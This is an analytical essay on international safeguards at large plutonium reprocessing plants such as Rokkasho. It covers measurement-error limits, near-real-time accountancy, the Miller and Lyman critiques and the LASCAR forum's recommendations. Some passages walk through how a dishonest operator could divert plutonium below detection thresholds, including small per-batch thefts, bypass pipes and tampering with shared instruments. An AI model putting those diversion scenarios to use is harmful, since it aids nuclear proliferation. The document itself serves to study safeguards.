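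Twelve equal balances a year would each cover about 667 kg of plutonium. A 1 percent error is then 6.7 kg, so the detectable loss falls from 263 kg a year to about 22 kg a month. This ignores errors in measuring the plutonium inside the plant at the start and end of each period, which matter more as the periods get shorter. THORP, one of the large British plants at Sellafield, could have nearly 600 kg of plutonium in process at once. Its designers hoped to measure that inventory to within about 2 kg (one standard deviation), while a 1 percent error would be 6 kg. The table applies both figures to a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, treating the errors as independent and allowing a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each balance.

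| Accounts closed | Plutonium processed | Detectable loss if the inventories are exact | With a 2 kg error in each inventory | With a 6 kg error in each inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 263 kg | 263 kg | 265 kg |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 22 kg | 24 kg | 36 kg |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 5 kg | 11 kg | 28 kg |

Weekly accounts would meet the 8 kg goal for a sudden loss if the inventories were exact, but with the larger inventory error they are only a little better than monthly ones. A bias that affects the opening and closing inventories equally cancels out, so the last column may be too pessimistic for a plant running steadily. The bias is less likely to cancel during a startup, a shutdown or a breakdown, when the inventory changes.

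More tests also mean more false alarms. If each monthly balance has a 5 percent false alarm rate, an honest operator has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To keep that chance at 5 percent for the whole year, inspectors would have to raise the alarm level, which would increase the smallest detectable monthly loss from 22 kg to more than 28 kg. Laboratory analysis can add further delay. In the early 1990s, preparing, shipping and analyzing an IAEA sample could take up to three months, too long to meet a one-month detection goal.

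NRTA is better at detecting a sudden loss than a slow one. If a state takes 22 kg in one month, there is a 95 percent chance of an alarm. If it spreads the same theft over a year, it takes less than 2 kg a month, and the chance of an alarm in any one month rises only from 5 percent to between 8 and 9 percent. Inspectors can add the monthly figures together, but how much this helps depends on whether the measurement errors are random or systematic. If all the errors were random, inspectors could detect a loss of about 76 kg over the year. If all were systematic, the detectable loss would be 263 kg, the same as if the plant closed its accounts only once a year.

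Statisticians have developed better tests than simply adding up the MUF, such as Page's test, which tracks how the running total changes. Random errors make the total wander, whereas steady theft makes it rise steadily, so inspectors check whether the latest figures fit the earlier ones. Experts disagreed about how much such tests would add, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that measurement quality was the real limit.

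Inspectors can remove some systematic error by comparing a plant with its own past. During a period when they are confident that nobody is diverting material, they record a series of MUF figures and treat it as normal for that plant. But an operator who was planning a theft could add and remove material at random during this period, so that large variations would look normal later. The IAEA intended to guard against this by comparing similar plants, but there were very few plants to compare, and most had unique designs.

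The IAEA's report on TASTEX was more hopeful. It argued that an operator has to falsify the records grossly to hide a large sudden theft, so inspectors need to check quickly but not very accurately, while a slow theft requires accurate checks but gives inspectors more time to make them. Since no check has to be both fast and highly accurate, there is good reason to run monthly and yearly checks side by side, but extra time does not remove a systematic error. Two studies from the mid-1980s, cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, estimated the smallest losses NRTA might detect at large plants. One put the limit at about 17 kg for a sudden loss and 24 kg for a slow one, and the other at 15 to 30 kg. Some experts thought 8 kg might be possible for a sudden loss. By the formula above, detecting a loss of 24 kg over a full year would require a total error of about 7 kg, or less than 0.1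 percent of Rokkasho's plutonium.

### Miller's critique and what followed

In 1990, halfway through LASCAR's work, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. His paper was published by the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists revisited it in 2005 in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* According to Lyman, Miller used a 1 percent error because that was the IAEA's own figure for what a reprocessing plant could be expected to achieve. Miller calculated a detectable loss of 246 kg for Rokkasho, more than 30 significant quantities. This is slightly less than 263 kg, which implies that he assumed about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year.

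Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by whether they met the detection goals. His reasons were the credibility of the international system and the risk of theft by insiders. The IAEA has no formal responsibility for stopping a worker from stealing plutonium, but a government that has to meet a strict international standard will also keep better track of its own employees.

Miller accepted that three technical improvements could change his conclusion: smaller errors in the process area, weekly NRTA, and better measurement of plutonium in waste such as hulls and sludge. Lyman found little progress on any of them by 2005. The IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was still 1 percent in 2001. Weekly NRTA would reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg if inspectors could take a full physical inventory every week, but it takes about a week to clean out and measure a large plant. Inspectors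 would have to measure the material in process instead, which would introduce errors. New neutron counters worked well on pure material but added little for dirty, mixed waste.

The IAEA had already made one concession to the problem. Until the mid-1980s it judged material accountancy by an "accountancy verification goal", which the Office of Technology Assessment gives as 8 kg of plutonium or 3.3 percent of a plant's annual throughput, whichever was larger. For a plant like Karlsruhe the two figures were about the same. For Rokkasho the goal would have been 264 kg, so the IAEA could have met it without being able to detect the loss of 30 bombs' worth of plutonium. The IAEA left this goal out of its revised criteria in 1991. Some people thought it was moving to a stricter standard, but Lyman suspected it was hiding how weak conventional accountancy was. The change is hard to interpret because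 dropping a lenient goal does not improve the measurements.

Lyman also cited experience at working plants. In January 2003 Japan admitted that, since 1977, Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the fuel was supposed to contain, nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium the plant had handled. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the hulls and 29 kg to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. Part of the gap may never have existed, because the figure for the fuel came from reactor calculations, but that possibility doesn't help an inspector decide whether 59 kg is missing.

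By 1994, a neighboring plant at Tokai that made plutonium fuel could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator believed that powder had stuck to the insides of the sealed gloveboxes where the work was done. Instruments could measure this powder from outside, but only with an overall uncertainty of about 15 percent, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It asked the operator to open the gloveboxes, and the operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute made the matter public. The cleanup and new equipment cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that the shortfall was down to less than 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium had been in the plant all along, but showing this took more than two years after the story came out, against a goal of one month. Lyman also cited a recent leak at THORP that went unnoticed for months,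 although the plant's operator described its NRTA as fully operational.

Lyman proposed, among other things, accepting more false alarms, as people had done at airports after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This would help where measurements are already fairly good, but it could not help much with annual accounts at Rokkasho. With a standard deviation of 80 kg, inspectors who wanted a 95 percent chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would have to raise the alarm in about 94 of every 100 years in which nothing was missing. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives more weight to the drawbacks of false alarms, warning that operators who get too many may start to ignore them or even switch the system off.

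By then the critics could cite Shirley Johnson, who had run the IAEA's Rokkasho project. According to Kuperman and colleagues, she acknowledged in 2006 that even an overall error of 0.7 to 0.8 percent would leave the IAEA far from its 8 kg goal. By the formula above, the detectable loss over a year would still be 184 to 211 kg. They also quote her *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009), in which she calculated the same 80 kg uncertainty for Rokkasho and said it was why the IAEA required additional measures. In *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, Jones (2020) still put the accuracy of many IAEA measurements at about 1 percent. He concluded that plants of this kind should not be in countries without nuclear weapons.

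### Whether other evidence can make up for weak accounts

LASCAR finished two years after Miller's paper and concluded, in Kurihara's summary, that techniques for effective safeguards were available. The forum does not seem to have thought that the accounts would reveal an 8 kg loss, so its conclusion may not contradict Miller's. According to Ehinger and Johnson, it recommended NRTA but said that measurements needed to become more accurate. They write that people had always recognized that the available measurements had "inadequate sensitivity and reliability to statistically detect the diversion of a significant quantity" at a commercial plant. They wrote this in 2009, with hindsight, but it fits the IAEA's earlier use of a more lenient goal.

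The IAEA responded by collecting other evidence that the plant was doing what its operator had declared, an approach that Ehinger and Johnson call "Operations as Declared". The operator tells inspectors what it plans to do and then what it has done. Inspectors compare these declarations with continuous readings from the tanks, random samples, operating records and what they see on short-notice visits. They can also check the waste for elements such as americium and curium, which should be present in predictable amounts if the plant is running normally. The forum's other recommendations, on seals, cameras and design checks, add to this evidence.

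This helps because a state has to get the liquid out of the building as well as keep its theft within the measurement error. Early in the process, where the solution is dilute, 8 kg of plutonium is spread through about 4,000 liters of highly radioactive liquid, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The state would need pipes and valves leading to a shielded place outside the monitored area, and it would have to replace what it took with a similar solution containing little plutonium. Every false reading would also have to agree with the readings from neighboring tanks. An operation like this could leave traces even if the plutonium missing from the annual accounts was far less than 263 kg.

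The argument is weaker near the end of the process, where the same 8 kg fits into 30 to 40 liters of concentrated solution. A state that spread the theft over a year would need to remove less than a liter a week. Guards and locked doors protect the finished plutonium from outsiders and dishonest employees, but they would not stop the operator itself. A hidden bypass pipe is a concern throughout a large plant, because more than 1,000 pipes and other lines pass through the shielding.

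Inspectors also depend on the operator knowing what is happening in its own plant. John Googin, a senior consultant at Oak Ridge, told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1993 that even well-meaning operators of a large plant do not always know where significant amounts of material are. If he was right, an honest operator could submit a wrong declaration, and inspectors would have to spend time on many innocent discrepancies.

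Lyman saw the system's reliance on cooperation as the larger problem. The Rokkasho system's developers said the most important reason for its success was open and full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. Lyman replied that such a system would probably fail where the state was hostile, which is where it would matter most. His objection applies strongly to evidence that only the operator can supply, but less to instruments that the inspectors control. A state that suddenly stopped cooperating would also at least give the inspectors a warning. But the IAEA never had enough money or space at Rokkasho to control everything itself.

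The dispute is hard to settle because only one side can quantify its case. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed with the IAEA that people who look only at measurement precision underestimate safeguards, but it also found the value of the other measures very difficult to quantify. The annual accounts add almost nothing to the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss. If the overall chance is really 90 percent, nearly all of it must come from the monitoring, and nobody has a record of real thefts from large plants to check that figure against. In 1995 the office wrote that the IAEA had neither shown that it could safeguard a plant like Rokkasho nor considered the possibility that it could not.

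The two sides also use the word "effective" differently. The IAEA's 2001 glossary, quoted in NTI's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022), defines effectiveness as the extent to which safeguards achieve their objectives. The standard safeguards agreement names two objectives: to detect the diversion of significant quantities in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Miller applied the first literally, using 8 kg, one month and 95 percent as the test. Kurihara's summary does not define "effective", but LASCAR's conclusion makes more sense if it means that all the techniques together would put a state at serious risk of getting caught.

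IAEA officials sometimes relied on a third meaning. In 1993 they said that none of the difficulties at reprocessing plants had prevented inspectors from meeting their "inspection goals". As the Office of Technology Assessment explains, these goals depended on a detailed list of tasks, such as verifying certain records and counting certain items. Inspectors could complete every task and still have little chance of using the accounts to detect an 8 kg loss.

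Material accountancy at a plant like Rokkasho failed Miller's test of effectiveness, and Johnson's own figures support Miller's conclusion. The broader claim is plausible for a country like Japan, where the operator let inspectors install monitoring equipment throughout the plant, but it rests on judgment rather than a measured detection rate. The accounts still limit how much a state could take even if it fooled the monitors. The state would probably set off an alarm if it took more than about 22 kg in a month, assuming a 1 percent error and exact inventories.

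## Choosing the safeguards measures: what the forum recommended

As Johnson and Ehinger write in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (2010), LASCAR's members did not expect better bookkeeping to be enough. Most of their advice was therefore about other evidence inspectors could gather.

The experts studied four large plants that were either running or planned for the 1990s, according to the published abstract of the *Report of the LASCAR Forum*. They concluded that "appropriate combinations of the many possible techniques" could make inspections effective and efficient, as long as inspectors examined each plant's design in good time. Howsley, Burrows and colleagues (1997), in *Safeguarding of large scale reprocessing and MOX plants*, quote this conclusion with approval. They worked for British, French and Japanese organizations that handled plutonium, so their paper gives the view of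 the people being inspected. (MOX is reactor fuel that contains plutonium.)

Ehinger and Johnson group the forum's advice under seven headings.

| Area | What the forum advised |
|---|---|
| Design information | The operator and the state should submit it early, and inspectors should keep checking it throughout the plant's life |
| Accountancy | Use near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), improve the measurements, and monitor the process with unattended instruments |
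| Containment and surveillance | Use the inspectors' own seals and cameras wherever possible, and two systems where material is hard to reach |
| Operator's instruments | Separate instruments are preferable, but inspectors may use the operator's if they can authenticate the data |
| Data collection | Computerize it, and give inspectors access to the operator's accounting system |
| Laboratory | Build one at the plant for the inspectors' samples |
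| Research | The IAEA, the state and the operator should work out what they still need to develop |

### Inspecting the plant before it becomes radioactive

The best time to look for a hidden bypass pipe is during construction. Once the plant starts dissolving spent fuel, radiation keeps people out of most process cells, the shielded rooms that hold the tanks and pipes. Before then, inspectors with accurate drawings can walk through the cells, trace the important pipes and list the openings in the shielding through which someone could move plutonium.

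Inspectors can also watch the operator calibrate the tanks. The operator adds known amounts of liquid and records the gauge reading after each addition, which gives a curve for converting later readings into volumes. Inspectors who record the same readings can calculate their own curve. If they accepted the operator's curve without checking it, the operator could understate every batch by the same percentage.

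These checks lose their value if someone can alter the plant afterwards. Ehinger and Johnson conclude from Tokai that inspectors need either continuity of knowledge (unbroken evidence that what they checked has not changed) or a way to repeat the check. The forum therefore wanted design verification to continue for the life of the plant. The operator would have to report modifications, and inspectors would have to examine them.

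Drawings can contain trade secrets, and some would also help another country build a reprocessing plant. Ehinger and Johnson suggest storing the most sensitive ones at the plant under both IAEA and state seals. Inspectors can then consult a drawing without taking a copy to Vienna, and nobody can replace it without breaking a seal.

The existing rule let an operator wait until six months before startup to provide design information. This suited designers, who could finish their work without outsiders asking for changes, but it had led to the expensive retrofits at Tokai. The forum expected early information to let the parties discuss the inspectors' equipment while there was still room for it, and to let the IAEA estimate the staff and money it would need. Early drawings are of limited use, however, if the inspectorate has not decided what to ask for.

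### Keeping track of material that inspectors have already measured

Retrieving a can of plutonium powder from a crowded store and measuring it both take time, so inspectors want to measure it once and then show that nobody has touched it. They can put a seal on the can or its compartment and point a camera at the only way out. If the seal is intact and the camera shows no movement, they can still rely on the earlier measurement.

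This method depends on equipment that can fail. If a camera stops recording for a night, inspectors don't know what happened in front of it during that time, and they may have to measure the contents of the store again. For material that is hard to reach, the forum recommended dual containment and surveillance, which means using two systems that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a seal and a camera, so that inspectors can rely on one if the other fails.

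Using two systems can greatly reduce re-measurement. Suppose a store has 500 compartments, and each system fails at 2 percent of them in any month. With one system, inspectors would have to re-measure ten compartments a month. With two systems that fail independently, both would fail at the same compartment only about once every five months. The benefit is smaller if one fault, such as a power cut, can disable both.

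The forum's alternatives, repeating measurements or posting inspectors to keep watch, would have taken more staff time. Repeating measurements also exposes workers to more radiation because they have to handle the plutonium again. Keeping one inspector on each of three shifts, as at Tokai, uses 600 inspector-days over 200 days of operation. If instruments could cover two of those shifts, the IAEA would save 400 inspector-days.

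Cameras are less useful in the process area, where the plutonium is inside pipes, so one approach is to monitor the places where it could leave. Bleck, Cameron and Camp (1980), in *Containment/surveillance concepts for international safeguards in reprocessing plants*, had already designed and evaluated systems for watching the openings in a plant's containment. Inspectors first need the design checks to find out which openings matter. *Research and development of safeguards measures for the large scale reprocessing plant* (Kikuchi, Sato and colleagues, 1994) reports that Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center later worked on a radiation monitor for gates, linked to surveillance equipment. Such a monitor can show that something radioactive has passed even when no inspector is there.

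### Getting data and samples to the inspectors faster

People copied charts by hand at Karlsruhe, but the IAEA also first used computers there to store and evaluate inspection data, which let inspectors carry their results back to headquarters on floppy disks instead of in paper bags. A plant with far more instruments would produce too many readings for people to copy, so the forum recommended a modern distributed system, in which small computers near the instruments collect the readings and send them to a central computer. If each small computer also keeps a copy, the record can survive a broken cable or a fault in the central computer.

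The forum also wanted inspectors to have access to the operator's accounting system. They could then compare a declaration with the instrument readings soon after the operator made it, without waiting for a monthly report. Collecting the readings automatically saves inspectors' time and makes some deceptions harder. If a tank's recorded level drops, the operator has to explain where the liquid went, even if no inspector was there to see it.

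Inspectors also needed laboratory results sooner. IAEA samples from a Japanese plant normally went to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. The forum recommended an inspectorate laboratory at the plant to cut shipping costs and get results in time. Samples could stay under the inspectors' control, and staff could analyze larger samples than the dried ones sent to Austria. The plant could also recycle the leftover solution.

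Using the operator's laboratory would have been cheaper, but the operator would have been checking its own figures. At Karlsruhe, a neighboring research institute had analyzed the samples with IAEA inspectors taking part, which avoided that problem without a new building. Rokkasho had no such institute nearby. A dedicated laboratory costs a lot to build and needs trained staff even when the plant is idle, so it makes sense only at a plant that produces many samples.

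### Separate instruments or shared ones

The hardest choice was whether inspectors should install their own instruments in the process area or use the operator's. This choice affected most of the other recommendations, because NRTA and computerized data collection both depend on readings from inside the plant.

For example, the gauge on a tank of plutonium solution blows air through tubes that end at different depths in the liquid. The deeper the liquid above the end of a tube, the more pressure it takes to push out a bubble. A sensor outside the shielding measures this pressure and sends an electrical signal to the operator's control system, where the calibration curve is used to convert the reading to a volume. Inspectors can connect to this measurement chain at several points.

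| What the inspectors use | What they share with the operator |
|---|---|
| Their own tubes, pressure gauge and cable | Only the tank |
| Their own pressure gauge, connected to the operator's tubes | The tubes and the air supply |
| A branch of the signal from the operator's gauge | The tubes, the air supply and the gauge |
| A copy of the figures in the operator's computer | All of the above, plus the operator's cables and software |

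The arrangements get cheaper toward the bottom of the table, but they give a dishonest operator more ways to interfere. The operator could disturb the air supply, adjust the gauge, replay an old signal through a device connected to the cable, or edit the figure in the computer. Separate tubes and gauges prevent most of this, but every extra tube has to pass through the shielding, so the designers need to provide for it before construction. The cost and space add up across dozens of tanks.

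If inspectors take a branch of the signal, they have to authenticate it, which means showing that the data come from the stated instrument and that nobody has altered them. They can start by enclosing the gauge and the splitter in a box that shows damage if opened. Electronics inside the box convert the reading to a number and add a digital signature, a code calculated with a secret key. If anyone changes the number later, the signature no longer matches. The signed data can then travel along a cable that the inspectors do not control, while the operator receives its own copy of the signal.

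Inspectors need other checks to confirm that the gauge is measuring the right tank and measuring it correctly, because a valid signature shows neither. They can arrive at short notice with a portable pressure gauge, take a random sample, or compare the readings with those from neighboring tanks. They can also test the cable between the gauge and the electronics if it runs outside the box. One instrument for optical cables sends in pulses of light and times the reflections, which can reveal a break or an added connection. Ehinger and Johnson list these methods with the benefit of later experience, and some of the network software they mention did not exist in 1992.

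Every party also has to be able to reach its own conclusion. The IAEA must be able to establish what was in the tank without taking the operator's or the state's word for it. The state has to check the operator for its national accounts but should not be able to use its knowledge of the equipment to help the operator deceive the IAEA. The operator has to be confident that a fault in the inspectors' equipment will not disturb the plant.

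Johnson and Ehinger write that neither the operator nor the state should normally receive the IAEA's results before the operator has made its declaration. Otherwise the operator could adjust its figures to match. A shared gauge weakens this protection, because the operator already knows one of the readings the inspectors will use. The inspectors can still keep their sample results to themselves and delay the other parties' access to data from inspector-controlled instruments.

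Ehinger and Johnson describe the forum's position on sharing instruments inconsistently. In their history's list of recommendations, separate instruments are preferable, but using the operator's is "desirable and sometimes unavoidable" when money and space are short. Later in the history, they write that LASCAR recommended joint use, preferably of the operator's systems. In their 2010 paper, they write that the forum recommended that the IAEA and the state share instruments where possible, and share with the operator in some cases. The members most likely thought separate instruments were better in principle but expected a good deal of sharing in practice.

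In *Use of fuel reprocessing plant instrumentation for international safeguards* (1977), Ayers had already proposed using a plant's redundant instruments to check its main measurements, but only after someone had proved the method in an operating plant. Inspectors at Karlsruhe had since used the operator's charts several times to resolve discrepancies, which gave some grounds for confidence.

The forum studied the chemical separation area, where inspectors could least easily add instruments later. The operator had good figures at both ends of this area but not for what happened in between. In *Safeguards in the chemical separation area of a reprocessing plant*, R. D. Marsh of British Nuclear Fuels gave LASCAR's objective as safeguards that were efficient as well as effective. Efficiency mattered to operators like British Nuclear Fuels because inspections take up staff time and can interrupt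 production.

Howsley and colleagues, two of whom also worked for British Nuclear Fuels, set out the operators' case more fully six years later. They considered both separate instruments and branches from the operator's equipment acceptable ways to monitor a process independently. They also pointed out that inspectors can record data while they are away, and that the operator does not know which part of the process inspectors are looking at. That uncertainty is an advantage of broad access to the operator's signals, because if inspectors have only a few instruments of their own, the operator can see where the instruments are and avoid those places.

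Separate instruments have an advantage even when the operator is honest. If the only gauge on a tank drifts by 1 percent, the operator and the inspectors will both get the same wrong reading. Authentication won't reveal the error, but a second gauge might. Shared instruments also complicate repairs, since a technician may have to break an inspector's seal to replace a faulty part.

Because space was limited, the forum had good reason to accept some sharing of instruments. The case for separate instruments was strongest at the input and output tanks, where one biased gauge could distort the whole account. In the many tanks between them, inspectors could compare each reading with those from neighboring tanks, so they had less need for their own gauge on every tank. The financial argument for sharing was weaker, because it depended on the cost of authentication, which was higher than expected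 at Rokkasho.

### Following one batch through the plant

The measures are easier to judge together. Suppose a batch of dissolved fuel contains 20 kg of plutonium in 10,000 liters of solution, and the operator wants to secretly keep 1 kg of the plutonium.

The operator's first opportunity is at the input tank, where it could declare only 19 kg. If it understates the volume by 5 percent, the declared volume won't match the inspectors' reading of the tank's level, provided they have checked the calibration. If it dilutes the sample instead, the inspectors can compare the sample's density with the density the tank's gauges show. Controlling the sample from the tank to the on-site laboratory would also make dilution difficult. The operator might also send some undeclared solution around the tank, but inspectors look for such bypass routes during construction. Cameras and records at the start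 of the process would also show that the plant had cut up more fuel than the declared batches account for.

Now suppose the operator declares the full 20 kg and removes 1 kg of it during chemical separation. At the initial concentration, 1 kg is in about 500 liters of liquid, so gauges on the tanks would show 10,000 liters leaving one tank and 9,500 arriving in the next. The operator could replace the missing liquid with something else, but a density measurement or a random sample might reveal the substitution. Inside the separation equipment, the solution mixes with other liquids and its volume changes, so inspectors couldn't simply compare volumes. They would have to rely more on NRTA and on knowing where the pipes go.

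The operator might instead claim that the missing kilogram went out with the waste. The on-site laboratory could check this by analyzing a sample from the waste tank. A claim that the plutonium is stuck in the equipment is harder to check. Inspectors can compare the claimed amount with the amount normally held there, and if the operator kept making this claim, the total would soon exceed what the equipment could plausibly hold.

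After purification and evaporation, the whole batch fits into 75 to 100 liters, and the kilogram the operator wants is in only 4 or 5 of them. The main protections here are precise measurements, few exits, and radiation monitors on those exits. At the output tank, the inspectors measure the volume and analyze their own sample. If the operator has removed a kilogram since the last good measurement and declares the full amount, the inspectors' result will be about 5 percent below the declaration. If it declares the smaller amount, it has to explain the loss.

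Once the plant has turned the solution into powder and put it in cans, a false declaration would have to misstate what the cans contain or how many there are. Inspectors can weigh a can and measure the neutrons its plutonium gives off, so they would detect a can of harmless powder. After that, the seals and cameras in the store should reveal whether anyone has swapped or removed a can.

One kilogram is 5 percent of the batch, which makes this theft fairly easy to notice. A more careful operator might take 100 g from each of 80 batches. At 400 batches a year, it would have 8 kg in about ten weeks. Each theft would be only 0.5 percent of a batch, within the error of many measurements. A steady difference between the operator's results and the inspectors' might still stand out over 80 batches, but the operator could blame a poor calibration. The inspectors would then have to rely on the other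 measures to find out how the plutonium was leaving the plant. The operator would have to remove 50 liters each time near the input tank, but less than half a liter after evaporation.

### What the forum left open

LASCAR endorsed combinations of techniques but didn't settle how much weight each one should get. If the accounts look normal but a camera has failed, inspectors have to decide whether the remaining evidence is good enough. Howsley and colleagues thought inspectors should build up evidence and make an informed judgment, and that it was a mistake to try to turn everything into numbers. Their view was reasonable given the lack of data, but a judgment is harder for outsiders to check than a number. Howsley and colleagues also worked for companies that wanted the inspectors' judgment to be favorable.

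Howsley and colleagues complained that the inspectorates had largely added the new measures on top of the traditional checks, and they wanted some of those checks relaxed in return. They expected spending on equipment to free inspectors' time in the longer run. If the inspectorates kept every old check, inspection would be more thorough, but much of the expected saving would disappear.

In *Safeguarding reprocessing plants*, an IAEA paper, Shea and colleagues (1993) wrote that the methods then in use would need extensive effort before they could provide effective and efficient safeguards at the large new plants. In *Needs and obstacles in the international safeguards of large nuclear fuel reprocessing plants*, a study for the US Congress, Judson (1993) identified 30 or more problems. These involved professional staff as well as equipment, and some concerned the basic step of defining a safeguards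 approach for each plant.

The forum left the IAEA, the state and the operator to set their own research priorities. Kikuchi and colleagues describe the projects that the Nuclear Material Control Center chose in Japan, which included measuring the volume in a very large input tank, following transfers between buffer tanks, and estimating the plutonium inside evaporators and separation columns. The center based its choices on LASCAR's results and on a safeguards concept for commercial plants that Japan and the United States had agreed on under their nuclear cooperation agreement.

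## Applying the advice at Rokkasho

In 1991, a year before LASCAR finished, the IAEA set up a project office to design the safeguards for Rokkasho and have them ready when the plant opened. Ehinger and Johnson report that five people led it in turn over the next 15 years. In its early years, the office chose what to measure and worked out how to check the plant's design. Later it refined the methods and developed software for the inspectors. By the end, about 35 people were working on the project, including experts on loan from all five LASCAR states. The IAEA, the Japanese government and the plant's operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, shared the cost.

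Safeguards at the plant began on 31 March 2006, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, the paper by the operator and its contractor. Test runs with real spent fuel started the same year. On 4 June 2008 the IAEA approved what it calls an integrated safeguards approach for the plant.

The *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, defines integrated safeguards as the best combination of everything the IAEA may do under a country's safeguards agreement and its Additional Protocol. The Protocol is a later agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The IAEA started using integrated safeguards in Japan in 2004, after concluding that all the country's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use during 2003. The approach relies heavily on random inspections at short notice, and it has reduced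 the IAEA's work at some kinds of plant.

The system at Rokkasho therefore rests partly on a judgment about Japan as a whole. Another country could install the same instruments and not qualify for the same approach. Some Japanese experts wanted to take this reasoning further. *Final Report of the Third International Meeting on Next Generation Safeguards* (Lockwood, Peranteau and colleagues, 2011) summarizes a talk by Yusuke Kuno of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. He argued that in countries like Japan, inspectors should pay more attention to whether a plant's operations are transparent and less to the "mechanistic" pursuit of traditional safeguards. He thought random scheduling could cut inspection days at a plutonium fuel factory by about half. This would save a good deal of money, but it would make the inspections depend more on the judgment about Japan being right.

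### Early drawings and fixed contracts

Japan sent the IAEA preliminary design information very early, as LASCAR recommended, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority calls this good practice. The early information let IAEA staff visit the site and plan their work well ahead, but it had much less effect on the plant's design. Ehinger and Johnson blame the operator's contracts, which made changes very difficult. They don't say which contracts, but the operator had signed with SGN for the basic design in April 1987, 18 months before LASCAR first met. Once a design contract is signed, a customer may have to renegotiate the price and schedule to move a pipe.

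The IAEA was not ready either, because it had not settled on a safeguards approach when the first drawings arrived. The designers therefore did not know what instruments to leave space for, and by the time the IAEA knew more, the design was harder to change. LASCAR came too late to help much, because it delivered its report only a year before construction began in 1993. To influence the basic design, the forum would have had to start several years earlier, or the operator would have needed a contract that left room for later requests.

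The early information helped inspectors examine the building before it became radioactive. They could not check everything, so they verified the most important features completely and took small random samples of the rest. They traced and documented the critical pipes and went back to parts of some cells just before workers permanently closed them.

The operator's control system would monitor hundreds of tanks, and the IAEA judged that just under 100 of them mattered for safeguards. For the least important of these, the IAEA calculated its own calibration curves from the operator's data. For the more important ones, inspectors watched at least one calibration run and recorded the readings themselves, and for the most important they inspected three runs in full. Calibration was slow, partly because staff often had to set up measuring equipment inside cells that they would later seal.

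The calibrations will also be hard to repeat. In future the operator will have to add the liquid from accessible corridors, through pipes it may not have used the first time. If a new curve differs from the old one, the cause may be a change in the tank or the change in method. Ehinger and Johnson think the plant should have had permanent calibration equipment from the start.

At the project office's request, the European Commission's research center at Ispra, Italy, developed a laser scanner to record what the inspectors had seen. It measures the pipes and structures in a cell in three dimensions, so that inspectors can scan the cell again later and look for differences. By 2009, however, nobody had adapted it for the areas that were now contaminated, so inspectors could not yet use it to show that those areas still matched the precise record made before startup.

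### Faults in a tank, a sampler and the software

One major design flaw was in the input accountability tank, where inspectors get their first accurate measurement of the plutonium. The Japanese had built an exact copy of this tank at a test facility to study how well it could measure, but nobody found the flaw until workers had installed the real tank and were testing the plant without radioactive material.

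The designers had put sheaths around the gauges' air tubes to keep them steady during mixing. Air collected under the sheaths instead of bubbling away, so the gauges gave false pressure readings. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths off, which took a great deal of time and money.

Discovering this a year or two later would have been far worse, because radiation would have kept workers away from the tank. If the readings had been wrong by the same percentage every time, they would also have biased the accounts for the whole plant. Ehinger and Johnson do not explain why the full-size model failed to reveal the problem. Even with that model and the early drawings, the finished equipment had to be tested while people could still reach it.

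The sampling system caused a different kind of trouble, because it can't sample many vessels at the same time. Rokkasho has 23 automatic sampling stations, each serving up to 24 vessels. A needle draws solution into a small jug, and air pressure shoots the jug through a tube to the laboratory. The system is still far better than anything earlier plants had.

For the monthly inventory, inspectors had to avoid counting the same solution twice as it moved from one tank to the next. The operator ran simulations to plan the inventory, but the inspectors still could not get enough random samples at the cutoff time to verify it.

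The IAEA's remedy was to verify the inventory about every ten days, taking fewer samples each time. This left less time between any theft and the next inspection, but it meant three rounds of work a month instead of one.

It did not fix the system's other weakness, which is that samples need a lot of advance planning. The operator sends jugs to the stations on a schedule that the inspectors provide. An operator who knows which tank is next has some chance to prepare for it, so a random sample taken this way deters less than one taken without notice.

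The problem with the inspectors' software was simply that the IAEA started on it much too late. The program combines instrument readings, laboratory results and the operator's declarations, and flags any that disagree. To do this, it needs the declarations in a format it can read. By the time the IAEA had worked out what it needed, the operator already had its own format and its own way of sending data, and changing both was expensive. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that specifying the software should be part of designing the safeguards and should not wait until the instruments are in place.

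Software mattered so much because of the amount of data. Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems, which together produce hundreds of signals. One system has 142 neutron detectors, mounted on the gloveboxes where the plant turns plutonium solution into powder. The plant is in a remote part of Japan, far from Vienna, so the IAEA relied more on unattended equipment than it might have at a closer plant.

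Ehinger and Johnson think the plant has too many cameras, because inspectors spend a long time reviewing the pictures even with software to help. They suggest that a more inventive automatic system could have done the job in some of the difficult areas. They also write that the most valuable resource at Rokkasho was still well-trained inspectors who were present in the plant and noticed things.

### Whether to share the instruments

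LASCAR had accepted shared instruments as a way to save money and space, and Rokkasho used many of them. Ehinger and Johnson describe 18 kinds of safeguards equipment at the plant, not counting the software that analyzes tank readings.

| Who uses the equipment | Kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA alone | 1 | A scale and a detector for checking bottles of uranium product |
| The IAEA and the Japanese state | 12 | High-accuracy gauges on the 12 most important vessels; cameras and radiation detectors that follow the spent fuel; counters for canisters of plutonium powder |
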